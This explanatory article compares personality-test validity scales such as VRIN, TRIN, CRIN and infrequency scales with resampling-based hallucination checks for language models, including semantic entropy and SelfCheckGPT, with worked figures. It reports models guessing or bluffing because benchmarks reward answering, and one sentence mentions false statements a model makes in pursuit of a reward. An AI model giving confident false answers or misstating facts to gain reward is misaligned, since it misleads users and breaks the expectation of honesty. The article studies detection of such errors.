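# Consistency Checks for Unreliable AI Answers and the Validity Scales of Personality Tests

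## What personality tests and AI answer checks both try to detect

A personality inventory is a long questionnaire, often several hundred statements, in which people describe themselves. Psychologists use the answers to score traits or symptoms. Some inventories, such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), also contain validity scales, which are scores that psychologists use to judge whether the answers can be interpreted. They check, for example, whether the person contradicted themselves on items that mean nearly the same thing, or agreed with statements that almost nobody agrees with. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give unreliable answers, and engineers use a check that looks similar, in which they ask the model the same question several times and distrust answers that change. Psychologists were using validity scales decades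 earlier, and their methods may help engineers improve this check, especially for wrong answers that a model gives every time.

### A questionnaire and a birthday

In 2005 the psychologist John Johnson published a study of more than 20,000 people who had filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire online, rating each statement from 1 to 5. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, reexamined the data and found a respondent who had repeated the answers 5-5-3-3-3 until around item 142, then switched among similar patterns (1-1-3-3-3, 5-1-3-3-3, 1-5-3-3-3) until the end.

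This person was almost certainly not reading the statements, but no single answer shows it. An attentive person could give a 5 or a 3 to any one of the items, and a scoring program would turn the form into 30 subscores that look like anybody else's. Johnson had already removed 1,455 people for giving the same answer too many times in a row. This respondent stayed in, presumably because the pattern never has more than three identical answers in a row.

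Psychologists call this careless responding, or insufficient effort responding. Welz and Alfons prefer to define it as giving answers that do not depend on the content of the items, whether because the person did not read them, did not understand them or did not make the effort to think about them. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses are notably careless, and that many more people stop paying attention for part of a survey. It also happens in person. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave a paper questionnaire to 1,112 Turkish university students in their classrooms, with a research assistant present. One item told the students to tick "Neutral", and 126 of them ticked something else.

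The damage from careless answers is also hard to see afterwards. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a job satisfaction survey on a 7-point scale. Most people like their jobs well enough to score above the midpoint of 4, but careless respondents average close to 4, so they make the workforce seem somewhat less happy than it is without making the overall average look odd.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) provides the AI example. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

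Each of those dates is a hallucination, meaning a fluent answer from a language model that is false or has no support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that early language models often produced nonsense any reader could spot, whereas modern ones make errors in the same smooth prose as everything else. "15 June" looks like a correct answer, so a reader who saw only that reply would have no reason to doubt it, just as nobody could pick out the careless respondent from item 12 alone.

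### Why the answers vary

The three dates differ because a model produces text partly by chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

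If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks the most likely token more often. Raising it to 2 flattens them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so it gives the same or nearly the same answer whenever the question is repeated.

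Resampling means asking a model the same question several times with this random variation switched on, and measuring how much the answers agree. The temperature has to be high enough for disagreement to show up. Turning it down can make almost any model look consistent without giving it any more information.

### Why models guess

DeepSeek-V3 had permission to decline the birthday question and produced a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues trace this to both stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. They compare this with a simpler job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can turn a language model into such a sorter, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. So if the sorter makes many mistakes, the model must generate many errors, and under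 their assumptions its error rate is at least roughly twice the sorter's. Spelling has patterns that a model can pick up. Birthdays have none, and a model can only have absorbed them one at a time. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the analysis predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. (Einstein's is safe, because it turns up so often.)

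Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always gives a better chance of scoring than abstaining. A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Judged on accuracy alone, the older model is slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

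As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) points on average by answering. That is above zero only when p is more than 0.9, so "I don't know" is the better reply when p is lower.

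They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam, which fits better than comparing them to careless respondents. Someone who ticks 5-5-3-3-3 could have answered properly, since the questions were about their own habits and feelings, but didn't take the trouble. A student who bluffs is trying hard but lacks the information, and the same is mostly true of models that invent birthdays. This difference affects how many of the psychologists' methods we should expect to work on models.

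### Consistency in place of an answer key

Psychologists and chatbot users often have to spot wrong answers without correct ones to compare them with. Psychologists cannot check a personality inventory this way because no list of correct answers exists for how anxious or sociable a given person is. A birthday does have a correct answer, but someone who asks a chatbot for it usually doesn't know it. Looking it up works when a good source exists, though Alansari and Luqman note that such checks are very sensitive to the quality of the source. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore sought a method that would work even on questions to which no human knows the answer. Their measure, semantic entropy, is how widely a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, with answers that share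 a meaning counted as one.

A consistency check can reveal a problem even when the checker doesn't know the truth. A person has only one birthday, so someone who knows nothing about Kalai can tell that at least two of the three dates are wrong. Likewise, a psychologist who has never met a respondent can tell that something is wrong when the respondent calls themselves both talkative and quiet.

However, while contradictions show that something is wrong, their absence doesn't show that the answers are right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in all ten tries, though the correct answer is 1. The disagreement between those answers would have alerted a careful user, but if all ten had been 2, resampling would have given that wrong answer the highest consistency score.

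Test theory distinguishes reliability from validity. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated. The Standards themselves, published jointly by three American professional bodies in education and psychology, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use (quoted in Shepard, 2016). A test can be reliable without being valid. If the 5-5-3-3-3 respondent came back next month and ticked the same pattern, the two sets of scores would agree perfectly but still not describe the respondent's personality.

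*Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter in the American Educational Research Association's Standards, describes a basic consistency check in which people take a test again after a short wait to see how much each person's scores vary. Resampling is similar, but it has the advantage that a model starting each attempt in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier answers, whereas people may remember theirs and repeat them. Validity scales designed to detect contradictions get around human memory by using pairs of differently worded items within one sitting instead of repeating the same item.

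A wrong answer that a model gives in all or nearly all samples is a repeated error, the AI counterpart of a reliable but invalid score. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with such errors. The account in Kalai and colleagues suggests where they might come from. When a model has no information about a birthday, its probabilities should spread over many dates, so repeated tries should give different dates. But Kalai and colleagues also list other sources of error, including falsehoods in the training text and tasks that suit a particular model badly, and there is no reason to expect errors from these sources to vary between tries.

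### Scoring a detector

Researchers test how well such a check works by trying it on cases where they know the truth. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the check flags, and specificity is the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. Both need to be high, especially when bad cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questionnaires were filled in carelessly, a rate within the range that Bowling and colleagues give. A check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag 80 of the careless questionnaires. It would also flag 90 of the 900 attentive ones, so more than half of the flagged questionnaires would be attentive.

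Most checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a case counts as suspicious. Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. To compare detectors without choosing a cutoff, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the detector scores every bad case above every good one.

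Suppose an engineer asks a model six questions, ten times each, and scores each question by how many of the ten answers differ from the most common one. The three questions the model got wrong score 8, 6 and 1, and the three it got right score 5, 2 and 0. That makes nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The scores of 8 and 6 are higher than all three scores for right answers, while the 1 is higher only than the 0. The detector therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

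This is a respectable figure, and a cutoff of 6 would catch two of the three errors with no false alarms. The model repeated the remaining error in nine out of ten tries. To catch it, the engineer would have to lower the cutoff to 1, which would also flag two of the three correct answers.

### Three views

The relationship between consistency checks for AI answers and the validity scales of personality tests is open to dispute. One view is that repeated sampling is enough, because a large share of models' errors are arbitrary and change from one try to the next, and resampling can find those without an answer key. Another is that AI developers should borrow validity screening from clinical psychology. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) recommends this for models' reports of their own confidence, which would have to pass a test of whether they carry any information before anyone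 used them. Sceptics can reply that the method doesn't transfer, because a model's reports are the output of trained decision rules, not a self-description that could be honest or careless.

All three views have to account for the fact that a validity scale evaluates a whole set of answers, while a hallucination detector evaluates one answer at a time. When the validity score is bad enough, the psychologist sets aside the entire profile, including the answers to any items the person did read. A hallucination detector can flag an answer about a birthday and pass the next one.

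## How inconsistency and infrequency scales work, and how well they catch careless people

The MMPI has had validity scales since its publication in 1942. The early ones, for example, counted skipped questions or picked out people who gave unusually many rare answers. In 1989 the second edition, the MMPI-2, added two scales that check for contradictions (Pitta, 2016, *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form*). VRIN (Variable Response Inconsistency) detects random answers, and TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) detects people who give the same answer to everything. The real items are protected, so the examples below are invented.

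### Counting contradictions

VRIN uses pairs of statements that mean nearly the same thing, such as "I sleep badly most nights" and "I often lie awake at night". A person who answers "true" to one and "false" to the other gets a point, and a high total suggests that the answers don't depend on the statements' content.

Test developers find the pairs partly by statistics and partly by reading the items. Pitta describes the process for a short version of the adolescent MMPI, published in 2016. The developers started with the 478 items of the older adolescent test and correlated the answers to each item with the answers to every other item. They kept the strongly correlated pairs whose content also matched. They also wanted contradictions to be much rarer than chance predicts. Suppose 40% of people say "true" to the first sleep item and 60% say "false" to the second. If the answers were unrelated,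 24% of people would give that combination (0.4 × 0.6). If only 4% do, the contradiction is a sixth as common as chance predicts, so it is worth counting.

Suppose a scale has 50 same-meaning pairs. A careful person might contradict themselves on 10% of them and score about 5, because the statements are not perfect synonyms and people make slips. Someone who flips a coin for every item would contradict themselves on about half of the pairs and score about 25. Scores vary by chance, but a cutoff of 14 would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand people of either kind.

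People who stop reading for only part of the test are harder to catch. If someone answers a randomly chosen fifth of the items by coin flip and the rest carefully, 36% of the pairs will contain at least one coin flip. Half of those pairs and a tenth of the others will be contradictory. That makes about 12 contradictory pairs, few enough that most such people would pass.

A high score also doesn't explain itself. Pitta lists poor reading, limited English, confusion, fatigue and refusal to cooperate among the possible causes.

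### The person who always answers "true"

Someone who ticks "true" 50 times never contradicts themselves on a pair of items that mean the same thing, so their inconsistency score is 0, better than the careful person's 5. Adding more such pairs would not change that.

The answers are still useless. MMPI results are given as T-scores, scaled so that the normative sample (the ordinary people whose answers set the standard) has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Psychologists usually treat 65 or more on a clinical scale as elevated. When Pitta replaced all the answers of about 1,200 adolescents with "true", their average score for demoralization rose from 51 to 81. Replacing all the answers with "false" raised their average score for lack of positive emotions from 49 to 87. In both cases a psychologist would see signs of serious distress, even though the person might not have read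 any of the questions.

TRIN solves this with pairs of statements that have opposite meanings, such as "I am usually in a good mood" and "I rarely feel cheerful". Answering "true" to both adds a point, and answering "false" to both subtracts one. A large positive total indicates a habit of answering "true", and a large negative total indicates a habit of answering "false". Someone who answers by coin flip also contradicts themselves on these pairs, but gives "true, true" about as often as "false, false", so the points mostly cancel out.

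Each scale therefore misses what the other detects. Pitta cites results from an earlier personality questionnaire with similar scales. Its TRIN scale identified 97% to 99% of fixed responders, people who give the same answer whatever the item says, but did not detect random answering. Its VRIN scale identified almost half of the random responders but was poor at detecting fixed responders.

Resampling an AI's answer misses errors that the model repeats each time. TRIN detects a similar habit in test takers, answering "true" or "false" regardless of content, by pairing items with opposite meanings so that giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. The two habits are only loosely comparable, because a model that repeats a wrong birthday does not give that date in answer to every question.

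Fixed responding also occurs outside the laboratory. Ertuna and colleagues found signs that students who failed an attention check tended to agree with statements regardless of content. All six items worded in the opposite direction to the rest of the questionnaire were among the ten that careless answers distorted most.

### Adding the two kinds of contradiction together

People who mix habits, for instance by guessing for a while and then ticking "true" to the end, may do too little of either to reach the cutoff on VRIN or TRIN. CRIN (Combined Response Inconsistency) counts all the contradictions on both kinds of pair, without subtracting any. The developers of the short adolescent test introduced it because their test has fewer pairs. *By the Numbers*, a leaflet from Pearson, the company that sells the MMPI, lists CRIN among the new scales of the MMPI-3, the latest adult edition.

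The table shows the average score for each of five people when 20 opposite-meaning pairs are added to the 50 same-meaning ones. The careful person is assumed to contradict themselves on 10% of each kind of pair. The person in the last row is assumed to switch halfway through, with both items of each pair in the same half.

| Respondent | Same-meaning pairs (like VRIN, 0 to 50) | Opposite-meaning pairs (like TRIN, −20 to +20) | All contradictions (like CRIN, 0 to 70) |
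|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Flips a coin | 25 | 0 | 35 |
| Always "true" | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| Always "false" | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Flips a coin, then always "true" | 12.5 | +10 | 27.5 |

The mixed respondent scores only half as high as the coin-flipper on the same-meaning pairs, and half as high as the person who always answers "true" on the opposite-meaning pairs. Their combined count is much closer to the coin-flipper's. The combined count is worse at detecting someone who always answers "true", because most of the pairs can't detect that pattern, so psychologists still need TRIN.

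### Answers that almost nobody gives

Infrequency scales count rare answers to single items, so they need no pairs. Developers give a large set of true-false items to a normal sample, count how many people choose each answer, and keep the items on which one answer is very rare. Suppose they keep 40 items on which, on average, 5% of people give the rare answer. A careful person would then score about 2, and someone answering at random would score about 20. If the rare answer is "true" on 30 of the items, someone who always answers "true" scores 30 and someone who always answers "false" scores 10.

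Survey researchers often write items for this purpose, which they call bogus items. "I have never used a computer" is one, and in an online survey it is hard to agree with that and be paying attention. (Foils, the invented names that some tests mix in with real ones, have a different purpose, which is to catch people who claim knowledge they don't have.)

The MMPI's infrequency scale, F, is harder to interpret because many of its rare answers describe psychiatric symptoms. Few people in a normal sample report hearing voices, but a patient who does hear them may have read the question carefully. Pitta advises reading F together with VRIN. If both are extremely high, the person probably answered at random. If F is high and VRIN is only moderate, the person is either very ill or trying to appear so.

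Pearson's list of MMPI-3 scales puts VRIN, TRIN and CRIN under "content non-responsiveness" and F under "overreporting", but researchers don't all interpret F that way. *Evaluation of the Executive Functioning and Psychological Adjustment of Child-to-Parent Offenders* treated an F score of 120 or more as a sign of random answers. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* treated the same score as definite exaggeration of symptoms, but only after excluding patients with invalid VRIN or TRIN scores. Removing random responders first leaves fewer possible explanations for a very high F score.

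### Consistency without special scales

Most questionnaires have no validity scales, but researchers can look for carelessness in the ordinary answers. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, tested 14 ways of doing this. The simplest measure how fast people answered, or the longest run of identical answers. The 5-5-3-3-3 respondent got past the second kind of check.

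Psychometric synonyms extend the idea behind VRIN to rating scales. The researcher finds pairs of items on which people's ratings correlate strongly, for example above 0.60, whether or not anyone wrote them as pairs. Then, for each person, the researcher correlates the ratings on the first item of each pair with those on the second. A careful person who rates one item high tends to rate its partner high too, so the correlation is positive. For a careless person it is close to zero. Psychometric antonyms work the same way with items of opposite meaning, where a careful person's correlation should be negative.

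Personal reliability compares two halves of the same scale. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of conventional and resampled personal reliability in detecting careless responding*, work through an example with a simulated careful person and a simulated careless one. Each rates 20 items, four for each of five personality traits, from 1 to 6. The researchers average the even-numbered items for each trait, and separately the odd-numbered ones. The careful person's averages are:

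| Trait | Even-numbered items | Odd-numbered items |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Emotional stability | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.36. Half a scale is less reliable than a whole one, so the researchers correct for length with the formula 2r/(1 + r), which gives 0.53. The careless person, whose ratings are random, scores 0.18.

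But splitting by odd and even numbers is arbitrary, and another split can give a very different result. With three random splits, the careful person scored 0.87, 0.81 and 0.81, and the careless person scored 0.03, 0.26 and −0.47. Resampled personal reliability is the average over many such splits. With these three, it is 0.83 for the careful person and −0.06 for the careless one, a much clearer gap than before. Resampling here means regrouping answers the person has already given, whereas resampling a language model produces new ones.

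Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's answers are from the average pattern, taking into account which answers usually go together. Suppose that "I enjoy parties" and "I like meeting new people" both have an average rating of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at 0.8. Someone who gives both a 5 is unusually sociable and has a distance of 2.1. Someone who gives the first a 5 and the second a 1 has a distance of 6.3, even though each rating is just as far from the average as before. The method therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how attentive people answer, which is distorted if many people in the sample are careless.

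### Planting random answers

To test how well these scales work, researchers need questionnaires that they know contain careless answers. One way to get them is to take real, valid questionnaires and spoil the answers.

In *Detection of Random Responding on the MMPI-2*, Berry, Wetter and colleagues (1991) had people produce the random answers. They used seven groups, with 180 college students in total. One group took the whole test normally, and another filled in the whole answer sheet without seeing the questions. The other five answered the first 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 questions properly, then had their booklets taken away and were told to fill in the rest at random. VRIN, F and a version of F for the later part of the test were all sensitive to the random answers.

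Later studies mostly used computers. In *An Evaluation of the MMPI-2 and MMPI-A True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) Scales*, Handel, Arnau and colleagues (2006) removed the invalid questionnaires from the normative samples of the adult and adolescent tests and split each sample in half. They left one half unchanged and replaced between 10% and 50% of the answers in the other with "true" or with "false". If about one person in eleven answers this way, their results support cutoffs at or near those in the test manuals. In 2010 Handel and other colleagues applied the method to a shorter adult version of the MMPI. According to Pitta, the results broadly supported that version's manual cutoffs too, and its new TRIN scale was better than the old one at detecting people who always say "false".

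Pitta then did the same for the short adolescent test, replacing 10% to 100% of the answers. At a T-score cutoff of 80, TRIN flagged every questionnaire in which all the answers were "true" or all were "false". When only half the answers were replaced, it flagged 59% of the questionnaires with inserted "true" answers but just 15% of those with inserted "false" answers. This difference may be partly because the scale has eight pairs for catching "true, true" and only five for "false, false".

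VRIN did much worse. At the same cutoff, it flagged only 21% of the questionnaires in which *every* answer was random. Lowering the cutoff to 65 raised this to 74%, but increased false alarms among the unaltered questionnaires from 0.4% to 5.5%. The older adolescent VRIN, with 50 pairs, flagged 37% of the fully random questionnaires at the cutoff of 80.

This is far from the near-perfect separation in the 50-pair example, probably because the short test's VRIN has only 27 pairs and each seems to earn a point for just one of the four possible answer patterns, such as "true, false" but not "false, true". Someone answering by coin flip would then score about 7 on average, reaching 9 or more 21% of the time and 8 or more 36% of the time. These figures nearly match Pitta's results of 20.9% at the cutoff of 80 and 36.5% at the cutoff of 75.

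As the invented example would suggest, CRIN missed every questionnaire filled with "true" at a cutoff of 70, and every one filled with "false" even at 65. It also did not make up for VRIN's problem with random answers. At the cutoff of 80, flagging a questionnaire when *either* VRIN or CRIN was too high still caught only 26% of the fully random ones.

The adult test, the MMPI-2, seems to do better. Pitta cites a 1992 study by Paolo and Ryan in which VRIN, with a cutoff of 80, correctly classified 87% of random questionnaires and 97% of patients' questionnaires. A scale's length and scoring evidently matter a great deal, and a method that works in principle can fail if the scale has too few pairs of items.

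Computer-generated answers may also be too easy a test. Goldammer and colleagues cite an experiment by Niessen and others in which several indices were much worse at detecting careless answers from people than random answers from a computer. People who aren't reading don't answer randomly and may, for instance, settle into patterns or drift towards agreement.

### Telling people to be careless

The alternative is to ask people to answer carelessly. Goldammer and colleagues did this in five experiments. The instructions did not have the intended effect in one of them, which used online workers, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

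In Study 1, 357 German-speaking military conscripts watched a five-minute video in which an actor played a candidate for promotion, and then rated the candidate's personality on 60 items. The researchers randomly assigned the conscripts to three groups. One group of 119 was told to answer honestly. Another 118 were told to answer as if they had no interest in the survey and wanted to finish quickly without getting caught. The remaining 120 were told to start honestly and become careless for the last third. The questionnaire also contained three bogus items, including "I have never brushed my teeth".

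Resampled personal reliability identified the people who were careless throughout with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 would be guessing. Psychometric synonyms had an AUROC of 0.83, and the bogus items 0.76. Personal reliability's advantage over the bogus items was statistically significant, but the synonyms' advantage was not. The longest run of identical answers had an AUROC of only 0.64, perhaps because people trying not to get caught avoid obvious runs.

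Personal reliability worked almost as well for people who were careless only in the last third, at 0.86, while the bogus items fell to 0.66. With three bogus items spread at random over the questionnaire, a person who stops reading near the end may see only one of them, or none, after that point, but the personality items provide evidence throughout.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 341 other conscripts and a questionnaire in which all the items for a trait were worded in the same direction. Personal reliability (0.84) and the bogus items (0.83) now detected full carelessness about equally well. The longest run of identical answers did no better than chance, because a long row of 4s was no longer contradictory.

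Studies 4 and 5 each recruited 481 online workers, who filled in a 60-item questionnaire about themselves twice. The first time, everyone answered honestly. The second time, the researchers told some of them to answer carelessly, and tested whether the indices could tell these people's second attempts from their first. Study 4 included eight bogus items, while Study 5 instead had eight instructed items, which tell people to select a particular answer. The table gives the AUROCs for full carelessness.

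| Measure | Study 1 | Study 4 | Study 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled personal reliability | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Response time | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Longest run of identical answers | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Special items | 0.76 (three bogus) | 0.98 (eight bogus) | 0.84 (eight instructed) |
| All effective indices combined, without special items | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

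The eight bogus items in Study 4 caught careless people better than personal reliability did, so ordinary answers are not always better evidence than special items. Study 1 may mainly show that three bogus items are too few, but the participants and instructions also differed between the studies, so the number of items may not fully explain the different results. Goldammer and colleagues now recommend at least eight, although they warn that so many can annoy people in a short survey.

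### Were the combined scores tested on new people?

Combining the indices gave the best results. In Study 1, with the cutoff set to flag 5% of careful people by mistake, all 14 indices together caught 73% of the fully careless people, while the bogus items caught 47%. In Study 5, the combination caught all the fully careless people with 1% false alarms, while the instructed items caught fewer than 60%.

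These figures probably overstate the indices' accuracy. The researchers combined the indices using logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate careful questionnaires from careless ones. They then measured accuracy on the same questionnaires, and the main paper reports no test of the weights on new people. In Study 5, they fitted weights for 14 indices to 242 questionnaires, two from each of 121 people. With that many weights and so few people, the regression can fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real signs of carelessness. For some versions of the data in Studies 4 and 5, it failed to settle on any weights, which commonly happens when the predictors separate two groups perfectly.

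In Studies 4 and 5, the careless attempt always came second, when people had already seen the items, so some of them might have answered faster even if they had answered carefully. Goldammer and colleagues acknowledge that comparing people with their own earlier answers may have affected several indices, including response time.

The results for single indices are more trustworthy because they involve no fitted weights. Mahalanobis distance still had an advantage, because the researchers calculated it in a way that made the careful group the standard, and someone running an ordinary survey doesn't know who the careful people are. Personal reliability doesn't need that information, and it performed well in all four studies, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.93 across full and partial carelessness. This is the strongest evidence here that researchers can detect careless people from contradictions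 alone.

All the careless participants were acting, though, and people who are really careless may behave differently. They are also a minority, whereas half of the questionnaires in each comparison were careless. If the 73% from Study 1 held in the earlier example of 100 careless questionnaires among 1,000, the combined score would flag 73 careless people and 45 careful ones. The bogus items would flag 47 and 45. Psychologists disagree about whether removing the flagged people makes the remaining scores better at predicting behavior or symptoms.

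## The case for asking the same question many times

Checking a chatbot's answer by resampling requires only the question, whereas psychologists must test a set of items on a normative sample before they can use a validity scale. Resampling doesn't require the correct answer, a database to look it up in, or a collection of the model's past mistakes. Most versions don't require the model's internal probabilities either, which matters because some companies sell access only to a model's answers.

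Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to explain why this should work. A model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi will probably complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". "John Smith is a" could continue in many ways, so repeated tries give different professions, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Agreement between samples therefore suggests that the model has learned the fact.

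### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

The SelfCheckGPT method deals with long answers in which some sentences may be true and others false. The user gets the answer to be checked at a temperature of 0, then asks for 20 more at a temperature of 1. The method then compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 new answers.

The most accurate version uses a language model to check, separately for each new answer, whether it supports a given sentence from the first answer. A reply of "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, if 12 of 20 new answers support the sentence "She studied in Leeds", 7 don't and one reply is unclear, the score is 7.5/20, or 0.375.

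The researchers tried four other comparison methods. One uses a smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The method that needs the least computation counts words and scores a sentence by whichever of its words is rarest in the collected answers.

To test these versions, they had GPT-3, then a leading model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. They labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 73% were false. They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are false as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. Flagging sentences at random would score 0.73, the share of all sentences that were false. The version that asks a language model scored 0.93, and the inference version scored almost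 as high. GPT-3's own token probabilities, which ChatGPT did not reveal to its users, scored 0.88 at best.

The results were weaker on a harder test, in which the researchers left out passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and looked only for sentences that were completely false. Random flagging scored 0.30, and the best version scored 0.53. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with the 20 samples, raised the score to 0.65. A good source is still better than resampling, but for many questions the user doesn't have one.

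### Grouping answers by meaning

Short answers raise a different problem, because a program that compares text would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three answers, though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this in three steps.

The first step is to sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. The second is to put answers into groups by mutual entailment, so that two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes these judgments. The third is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

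H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the groups. The unit is the nat. Suppose seven of the ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats. If all ten answers mean Paris, the only group has a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible with ten samples.

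This is the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, so it requires access to those probabilities. The two versions seem to perform similarly. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives results for both with the model Falcon-7B on five sets of questions, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.013.

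Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. For each question, they also took one answer at a low temperature, had GPT-4 grade it, and checked whether high entropy predicted a wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers.

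They also compared semantic entropy with two methods that learn from graded examples. In the first, which scored 0.698, the model sees some of these examples and then judges whether its own answer is true. The second, which scored 0.687, trains a classifier on the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when the new questions came from a different set than its training examples. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is a large part of its appeal for questions that nobody has asked before.

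Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They did not design the measure to detect errors learned from false training text, false statements a model makes in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning, all of which may be the same every time the question is asked.

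Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless counted every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause. The trained classifier could in principle detect all kinds of error, yet semantic entropy beat it. They take this as a sign that confabulations were a main source of errors. That inference is reasonable for the six models they tested, which date from 2023, but later models may make a different mix of errors.

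### How newer models score

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's visible output. It tested them with four models released in 2025 on three sets of 500 open-ended questions. The sets were TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation). The table shows the AUROCs of semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, in that order, with five samples at a temperature of 1.

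| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.74 |

Semantic entropy averaged 0.76 and SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.78, close to the 2024 result. But on TriviaQA, both methods did worse with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which got almost 90% of the questions right, than with the two less accurate Qwen models. An accurate model may repeat its few trivia mistakes consistently, though the HotpotQA results don't show the same pattern.

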